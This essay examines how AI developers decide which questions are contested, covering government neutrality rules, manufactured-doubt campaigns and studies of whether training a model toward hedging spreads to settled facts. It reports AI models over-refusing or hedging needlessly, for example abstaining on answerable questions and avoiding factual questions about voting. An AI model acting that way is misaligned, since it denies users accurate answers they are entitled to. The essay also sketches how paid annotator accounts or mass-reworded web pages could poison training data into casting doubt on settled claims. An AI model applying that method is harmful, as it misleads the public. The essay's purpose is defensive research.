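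A topic can be called contested because there is no consensus on it or because reasonable people disagree about it, and these are different tests. The consensus test depends on which group is counted, since researchers agree that vaccines don't cause autism but the public doesn't. On moral questions, there is no obvious group of experts to ask. The reasonable disagreement test is close to Dearden's epistemic criterion, and both require someone to decide who is being reasonable.

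OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", and *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists it next to a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Under the objectivity rule, the assistant should fairly describe significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support. This resembles Wikipedia's policy of giving views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources. This approach works well on vaccines, where reliable sources agree, but on abortion such sources can establish only who holds which view, not which view is right.

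OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses reluctance to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. That reluctance is understandable, but a company can't avoid such judgments entirely. If a model presents both sides on euthanasia but only one on slavery, someone has judged that euthanasia is an open moral question and slavery is not.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat balance as a default that others can change. A business that builds a debate-practice app on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, and users can override OpenAI's objectivity rule. This makes sense when users know they are getting one side, but it would be more worrying in a news app whose readers didn't know about the change.

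Models also make many of the detailed decisions. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which Anthropic can use to train later models. A model may therefore have to decide whether there is a consensus on, say, a wealth tax. If it makes the same mistake across many rankings, later models could learn it. Anthropic sought feedback on the constitution from outside experts, but good advice on the wording doesn't ensure that a model applies the constitution correctly to each question.

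Companies also have a commercial reason to call too many questions contested. They sell to people on every side of politics, and telling a quarter of their customers that they are wrong about vaccines may lose more business than a vague answer would. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "rightly seen" as fair by people across the political spectrum, and the word "rightly" rules out winning approval by being vague about facts.

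### Governments

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Follow-up guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

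The wording on uncertainty is good because it would require a model to express doubt about the minimum wage but not about whether vaccines cause autism. The neutrality principle covers questions of value, such as abortion, but it applies to intentional judgements, so it may not cover a slant that a model picks up by accident from its training data.

The government enforcing these principles also takes sides. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion among the "ideological biases or social agendas" it is meant to keep out, although Americans disagree about whether such programmes are an ideology or a remedy for unfairness. Nothing in OMB's wording supports the president's claims about vaccines and autism, but a company that wants a federal contract might think it safer for its model to call the evidence mixed. This incentive applies widely because agencies must include the principles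 in all new orders for language models, as the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff.

China's government prescribes an ideology openly. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese chatbot has to treat Taiwan's status, for example, as a closed question, even though it is politically contested. The American rules apply only to models that the government buys, and the greater risk in the United States is that political pressure will make a settled question look open.

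### Manufactured doubt

Starting in the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity suggesting that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. In 1969, an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote that "Doubt is our product". In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade the public that climate science was uncertain. People who think experts are still arguing have less reason to stop smoking or support new laws, so these campaigns could work without convincing anyone that smoking was safe or that the climate was stable.

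Labelling by headcount rewards this strategy, because making a question look contested takes far fewer votes than winning it. Suppose that 1,000 honest annotators judge a settled claim and 950 get it right. The developer treats a question as contested if at least 20% of the votes go to the minority answer. A campaign that controls x extra accounts succeeds when

(50 + x) / (1,000 + x) ≥ 0.2

which takes 188 accounts. To win a majority for the false answer, it would need 901. With soft labels there is no threshold to cross, so every extra account reduces the model's confidence in the truth a little. With 188 accounts, the target for the right answer falls from 95% to 80%.

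Votes alone can't reliably expose a coordinated campaign by paid accounts. Aroyo and Welty's rule protects annotators who disagree with the crowd but agree with one another, and these accounts, given the same instructions, would agree perfectly. Hidden test questions catch careless workers, but paid accounts could answer those correctly and lie only about the campaign's target.

Alimohammadi and colleagues' proposal for Community Notes might help a campaign too. They would weight volunteers by how predictable their ratings are instead of by how much they agree with the majority. Each volunteer's weight is 1/σ², where σ measures how far their ratings typically stray from the formula's predictions, so a volunteer with a σ of 0.2 would have four times the weight of one with 0.4. This method protects sincere dissenters, and it cut the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about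 6%. But an account that follows a script is also predictable. The formula would attribute much of a one-sided campaign's voting to ideology, so accounts that pretended to belong to both camps would be more dangerous.

A campaign can also target the text that models learn from. A base model learns how often claims appear as well as what supports them, so thousands of new pages describing a settled question as open could make the model more likely to express doubt about it. Developers remove duplicate pages, but anyone can now use a language model to word each page differently.

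Experts are harder to fool with numbers, but a campaign can pay some of them. Tobacco companies funded scientists, and a panel with one member from each side of the smoking debate would have given the industry's doubts as much weight as the evidence.

Honest experts can also agree and still be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A chatbot trained on those doctors' judgements would have dismissed the idea that bacteria cause most ulcers, which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed to be right. It would also have made it harder for the correction to spread by repeating the mistake to every patient, student and journalist who asked.

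One way to tell such dissenters from a doubt campaign is by how each responds to evidence. Marshall and Warren offered a specific explanation that other doctors could test, while the tobacco companies kept calling for more research whatever the studies found. A developer can ask what result would change a dissenter's mind, and whether anyone has already found it.

### Making the choice open to correction

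Developers can't avoid choosing, but they can make mistakes easier to find and fix. A good start is to label claims instead of topics and to publish each label with a reason. Entries might look like this:

| Claim | Label | Reason | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines cause autism | Settled, false | A WHO committee found no causal link in its latest review | When a strong new study appears |
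| A moderate minimum wage reduces employment | Contested | Most studies find small losses or none, but some find large ones | Every year |
| Schools should turn away unvaccinated children | Contested | People weigh infection risks and parental choice differently | When the public debate changes |
| French law allows abortion on request up to 14 weeks | Settled, true | The text of the law | When the law changes |

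Published lists let outsiders find errors. Anyone can see that creationism is on Hoffmann and colleagues' list because they printed it. Forum AI publishes its general standards but keeps its full neutrality flowcharts proprietary, so outsiders can't check exactly how it classifies a prompt. It also keeps its test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. That is a good reason to hide the prompts, but not the labels or the reasons for them.

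Appeals would let people challenge a label, including experts whose field has changed its views. A campaign could flood the appeals process, as it could flood a vote, so reviewers should respond to new evidence or arguments and treat identical complaints as one.

Mixed panels suit questions of value. Forum AI chooses experts with different political and professional backgrounds. Phan and colleagues suggest developers could draw on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate about policy. They also mention simulating an assembly with language models. That would be cheaper, but some post-trained models greatly exaggerate the differences between political groups.

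On factual questions, a panel with equal numbers from each party could create false balance by giving half the seats to people who believe a popular myth. It would be better to choose people who use different research methods, have different funding sources and have reached different results. A panel on the minimum wage, for example, would include economists who have found large job losses as well as those who have found none.

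Scheduled reviews help correct experts' errors and account for changes in the law. The WHO committee has reviewed the vaccine question repeatedly without changing its answer, so reviewing a label needn't imply that it is in doubt. A fixed schedule also gives campaigners less power to force a review through public pressure. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes plans to keep adding test cases from real use that the rules don't yet cover, which would help reviewers find questions that nobody has thought to label.

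Labelling claims is the most expensive of these remedies. If each of Phan and colleagues' 500 topics contained 20 claims, someone would have to judge 10,000 claims. A language model could draft the labels, and people could check a random sample along with every claim on which models or experts disagreed. Developers could begin with the claims users ask about most and those where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as claims about medicines and elections.

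## Whether training for doubt spreads to settled facts

A model trained on 10,000 claims, each correctly labelled as settled or contested, will still face millions of others, and it may generalise too broadly from the examples. Training it to sound less sure about the effects of the minimum wage might also make it less sure that vaccines don't cause autism.

### Three ways to lower the same loss

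A model trained on split votes or balanced answers may learn which claims divide informed people, as the developer wants. It may instead learn to soften every answer a little, or to soften its answers on any topic that sounds controversial. Any of the three would improve its score on contested questions, so a developer who tests only on those can't tell which one the model has learned.

A distance measure shows why blanket softening can pay. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measure how far a model is from the votes with

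2 × |s − ŝ|

where s is the share of annotators who chose a label and ŝ is the model's probability for it. If two of three annotators chose the label and the model gives it 100%, the distance is 0.67. Lowering the model's probability to 90% cuts the distance to 0.47. On an item where all three annotators chose the label, the same change raises the distance from 0 to 0.20. For a model that always favours the majority label, softening every answer by ten points therefore improves the average only if more than half of the items are contested.

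Soft-label training can make a model less confident in all its answers, including settled facts, even when only a minority of the training items are contested. If the model can't tell which items are contested, it minimizes cross-entropy by giving every majority answer a probability equal to the average majority vote share. With a third of the items split two to one and the rest unanimous, that average is 89%. If the training data contains only items split two to one, the average is 67%, and no example raises the model's confidence in settled answers.

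A model may learn to soften its answers by topic rather than by the state of the evidence, because a word such as "vaccine" or "immigration" is much easier to detect. If every training question about vaccines has a balanced answer, the topic predicts the target perfectly, and nothing in the data corrects a model that relies on it.

### Soft labels on Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga measured the effect of soft labels separately on contested and unanimous items. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. All three annotators for a comment agreed in 66% of cases. Every annotator got at least 95% of the hidden test questions right, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement.

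The researchers trained two Arabic language classifiers, MARBERT and AraBERT, on hard labels, on soft labels, and on each annotator's labels separately. They tested both on each of three dialects and on all three combined, for eight settings in total. Compared with hard labels, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven settings, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. MARBERT showed the reverse pattern on Egyptian comments. Accuracy against the majority label barely changed.

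Soft labels did little to help the classifiers identify contested comments. The best AUROC was 0.66 with soft labels and 0.67 with separate annotators, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.60 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. In one setting, AraBERT treated 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, when only 25% were.

Training with soft labels must still have softened answers somewhat more on comments that divided the annotators or that the classifiers got wrong. More than half of the combined test set consisted of unanimous comments that the classifiers already got right, so taking ten points off every answer would have increased the average distance from the annotators' votes. Instead, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.46. Part of the change may also come from how Bazaid and Zubiaga chose which version of each classifier to keep, since they used distance from the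 votes for soft labels and accuracy for hard ones.

Agreement among three people is also weak evidence that an answer is settled. When two annotators in this study agreed, the third agreed with them only about 85% of the time, so a fourth would sometimes have disagreed with a unanimous label. A prediction of 90% might therefore be closer to the views of all Saudi speakers than 100% is. This reasoning doesn't justify a softer answer to the vaccine question, where the evidence determines the right answer. The study is good evidence that softening can spread from split items to unanimous ones within a single task, but it didn't test factual claims.

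Training on each annotator separately looks safer. It came closest to the votes on average, at 0.45 on the combined test set, and did not clearly make predictions worse on unanimous comments. But it moved predictions further from the votes on some contested comments.

### When "I don't know" spreads

Researchers have more experience with training models to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. In one common method, R-Tuning, the developer asks a model a set of questions, keeps its correct answers, replaces its wrong ones with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result.

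In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two models with 8 billion parameters, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The table compares the trained models with the same models simply prompted to abstain if unsure. The score, out of 100, rewards a model for still answering the questions it originally got right and for giving few wrong answers.

| Test questions | Llama 3, prompted | Llama 3, R-Tuning | Qwen3, prompted | Qwen3, R-Tuning |
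|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the training set's source | 78.7 | 77.3 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 61.4 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 83.3 | 69.9 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

Llama 3 lost few points on the kind of question it was trained on, but about 14 on web searches and 13 on science exams. A developer who tested it only on TriviaQA would have missed nearly all the damage. Qwen3 lost five points on web searches and gained five on science exams, so the spread isn't inevitable. The training also improved Llama 3's score for declining web search questions it would have got wrong, from 56 to 78.

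An and colleagues attribute needless refusals to contradictory training examples. A model sometimes guesses correctly, so training teaches it to answer one question and refuse another that it knows equally little about. They trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activations whether it would answer a question correctly, and kept only the quarter of examples for which the probe's predictions were most decisive. Training on these examples raised Llama 3's scores to 54.0 on web searches and 81.9 on science exams. An earlier study, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), also reduced needless refusals by selecting examples for certainty as well as correctness.

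Careless votes make some soft labels misleading in a similar way. Collecting more votes on items with two-to-one votes, and discarding those where the new votes don't confirm the split, might limit the spread of doubt, but An and colleagues didn't test this.

The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse both dangerous requests and questions they couldn't answer. When the training on dangerous requests came first, the models gave substantially fewer correct answers to ordinary questions. Models trained in the reverse order learned both kinds of refusal without this loss.

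Prompts can also cause models to abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. A meaningless option such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues attribute this behavior to instruction tuning and found less of it in larger models.

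This result is less serious than it seems. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked again, the models correctly answered 66% of the problems they had avoided. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models guessed whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they could solve only about a third of those they had avoided. The option also had little effect on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and none of the three models lost a full point on school science questions. Avoiding problems therefore seems to affect hard reasoning more than recall of well-known facts.

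### Evidence that doubt can stay where it belongs

The largest study of abstention suggests that post-training can increase doubt and accuracy together. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that depend on personal views. An answer counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or added caveats, so the test covers hedging as well as refusal.

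To see where abstention comes from, the researchers tracked Tülu 3, an open model, through post-training. Fine-tuning on sample answers and DPO generally made it better at abstaining and at answering questions that do have answers, but worse at abstaining when a question was missing details. The final stage, RLVR, reduced abstention. Two other models fine-tuned for reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even though reasoning made their answers more accurate.

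RLVR might therefore protect settled answers by pushing a model back towards firm answers after it has learned to express doubt, but it could also remove doubt that the developer wanted. Kirichenko and colleagues think that rewarding clear-cut correct answers has too much influence on how models handle questions that have no such answer. The models they tested are old, and newer training may include more unanswerable questions.

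Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the models rarely abstained when they shouldn't. They base this on precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which depends on the mix of questions. A model that abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 6% of answerable ones has a precision of 91% if half the questions are unanswerable. Its precision falls to about a third if only one in 20 is unanswerable, which is probably closer to ordinary use. Developers worried about settled facts should instead report how often a model abstains on answerable questions.

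A user's doubt doesn't necessarily weaken a model's answer either. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models. The user in each prompt was neutral, concerned or sceptical. If the models had learned to offer both sides whenever a scientific question sounds controversial, scepticism about climate change should have prompted them to do so.

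Training for doubt didn't spread to settled facts. Llama 3.1 used about three times as much language asserting the climate consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5 also became more assertive, though in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers barely changed. None of the three models used noticeably more false balance.

The models were less reliable in other tests. After five increasingly sceptical messages, Llama 3.1's statements of climate facts weakened by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 3, although its rebuttals of climate myths became stronger. It also rebutted vaccine myths less assertively when the user was sceptical. Cheon relied mainly on counting words, which can miss changes in meaning, but a separate comparison of pairs of answers about climate supported the main result. These models had gone through ordinary post-training, so the study can't show how they would behave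 after training meant to produce doubt.

### From political topics to neighbouring facts

Phan and colleagues report that rewarding balance alone pushed their model towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides of every political question, so their reward also penalises answers that avoid a verdict. Rewarding balance could cause the same caution about any settled claims included in the training topics.

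A model can also be cautious about a whole topic. According to *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro refused or avoided about 23% of a set of questions about voting, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided about 2%. Google had publicly restricted Gemini's answers about elections, so the refusals may have come from a deliberate rule rather than an accident of training. Either way, a user with a factual question about voting would have had the same trouble getting an answer.

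Other fine-tuning experiments show that narrow training can change how a model handles facts it never saw in training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers about food safety and tested whether they would correct users' false beliefs on unrelated topics. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. A model trained on pseudoscientific answers scored 0.10 and went along with a user who had stopped taking insulin because of "blocked chakras". A model trained on milder answers scored 0.58.

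This is strong evidence that the effects of training can spread, but those answers taught the models to be credulous rather than uncertain. The spread was more limited in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), where training a model to accept false claims presented in one style also made it accept them in other styles but did not harm its performance on ordinary tasks.

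Rewarding a supportive manner can also weaken corrections. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on grading rules that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It left claims that needed correcting unchallenged about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on rules that played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so a typical reward might do less harm. But a reward for balanced prose also favours a gentle tone, and developers should check whether it has the same side effect.

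### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to hedge or stay neutral on contested questions and then tested it on matched settled ones. Such a test would take fairly few resources, but it needs groups of claims for which the three kinds of generalisation would produce different results. The table assumes that the training data contains contested questions about vaccines and the minimum wage.

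| Group of claims | Example | Model learns which claims are contested | Model softens everything | Model softens by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, training topic | Schools should turn away unvaccinated children | Softer | Softer | Softer |
| Settled, training topic | MMR vaccines don't cause autism | No change | Softer | Softer |
| Settled, new controversial topic | Humans have caused recent global warming | No change | Softer | Softer |
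| Settled, quiet topic | Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | No change | Softer | No change |
| Contested, quiet topic | Copyright should last 70 years after an author's death | Softer | Softer | No change |

The researchers would train copies of one model on different numbers of examples, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, and leave one copy untrained. None of the test claims would appear in the training data. A developer could stop training earlier if doubt about settled claims rises only after many examples, but stopping early won't help if that doubt rises as fast as doubt about contested claims.

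Researchers should train a control model on the same questions with confident, one-sided answers. Any fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge, so without this comparison they might mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of training for doubt.

Each group needs separate scores for accuracy, stated confidence, hedging and false balance. An average across groups could hide the problem, as it nearly did in the Arabic study. Counting hedges isn't enough, because "probably" is a fault in an answer about vaccines and autism but may be right in one about job losses.

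Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader offers a better approach. It first labels each claim as valid, invalid, contested or value-based, then judges how the model responded. Its verdicts matched the human majority's on 92% of 299 examples. They built it to detect excessive agreement with users, so researchers would need to adapt and recheck it.

The test also needs enough claims to detect small changes. Suppose the share of settled claims that a model states firmly falls from 98% to 95%. Researchers would need nearly 600 claims per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, if they used different claims before and after training. Using the same claims both times would normally require fewer. They should also repeat some of the questions with a sceptical user over several messages, because Llama 3.1's answers about climate facts weakened in that setting.

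An audit could then search for failures that nobody anticipated. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for patterns in other models' behaviour. One task was to find contested subjects on which a model omits hedge words more than a third of the time. A developer who relied only on that search could fix every fault it found by making the model hedge everywhere. Searching for settled subjects on which the model hedges would catch this.

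Such audits need proper statistics. In a study by Madras and colleagues, when auditing models relied on their own judgement, at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false, on average across tasks. The researchers' method kept that share to about 10%. A few screenshots of a chatbot hedging about evolution are therefore poor evidence that it generally hedges about settled facts.

### What misplaced doubt does to readers

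If doubt spreads to settled facts, readers may not be able to correct for it. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read conflicting comments from two of the experts. Compared with the other participants, they thought the experts agreed less, and they were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy, even though they had seen the full count.

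A chatbot could have the same effect if it reported that nearly all researchers reject a link between vaccines and autism and then gave each side a paragraph. Adding an accurate percentage may not correct the false balance, and adding a fact-check may not either. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a guide to bias in news writing, cites research by Barrera and colleagues in which false claims swayed people even when a fact-check accompanied them.

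Hedging correct answers can also lead people to reject them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's answers. When the researchers added hedges only to wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged, 69% of the hedges were on wrong answers. Acceptance of the correct answers that it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Across all correct answers, acceptance fell by 18 points, but the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the size of the harm is uncertain.

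### Keeping settled answers firm

An obvious defence is to mix settled claims into the training data, with targets based on evidence instead of votes. If the model's confidence that vaccines don't cause autism drops to 90%, a target of 100% pushes it back up. But if the model can't tell settled claims from contested ones, these examples only raise its confidence in both. With nine settled claims for every contested claim on which votes split two to one, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives both kinds about 97%. That is nearly right for the settled claims but far too high for the contested ones, whose target is about 67%.

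Contrastive pairs discourage doubt from spreading to settled facts by rewarding the model for telling contested and settled claims apart. Each pair has one claim of each kind on the same topic, such as "schools should turn away unvaccinated children" and "vaccines do not cause autism." Suppose the target probabilities are 60% and 100%. A model that responds only to the topic does best by giving both claims 80%, for an average cross-entropy of 0.72 bits. A model that distinguishes them can lower this to 0.49. If the data contained only the contested claim, both models could do equally well.

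The pairs should also include contested claims on topics that rarely provoke heated debate, so that the model doesn't learn that only heated topics are contested. The wording shouldn't reveal which claims are contested. If every contested claim contains "should" and no settled claim does, the model can learn to respond to that word, and it will then treat contested factual questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, as settled.

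A developer can also penalise drift directly, by comparing the new model with the original on a separate list of settled claims:

loss = loss on contested claims + λ × average KL(q₀‖q)

Here q₀ is the original model's distribution over answers to a settled claim, q is the new model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave the right answer a probability of 99%, a fall to 98% adds 0.005 bits to the average for that claim, while a fall to 90% adds 0.10. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones. RLHF already has a similar penalty, but it applies to the prompts used in training, which may include few settled claims.

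The drift penalty would also preserve the original model's mistakes, so developers should use it only on claims the model already answers correctly and set firm targets for the rest. The penalty has to cover whole answers, because a model could keep the probability of "no" at 99% and then add that many scientists disagree.

Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and have a separate component estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained such a checker for Qwen3-14B. The system showed an answer only if the checker's estimate was high enough, and otherwise said "I don't know". Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the checker raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0%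 to 14.5%.

This method can't damage the answering model's knowledge because it leaves that model unchanged. The checker can still withhold correct answers, though, and it transferred poorly to Natural Questions. The system scored worse there than one that always answered "I don't know", because the scoring rule penalised errors heavily. A checker trained on trivia may be equally unreliable on vaccines or economics.

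A separate component can also adjust the wording of answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares one such method, which matches the strength of an answer's language to an estimate of its reliability, with a baseline of hedged answers. In one test with Mistral 7B, calibration error was 0.24 originally, 0.25 with hedged answers, and between 0.11 and 0.12 with the matching method. On contested questions, the reliability estimate would have to come from expert opinion or the spread of published results.
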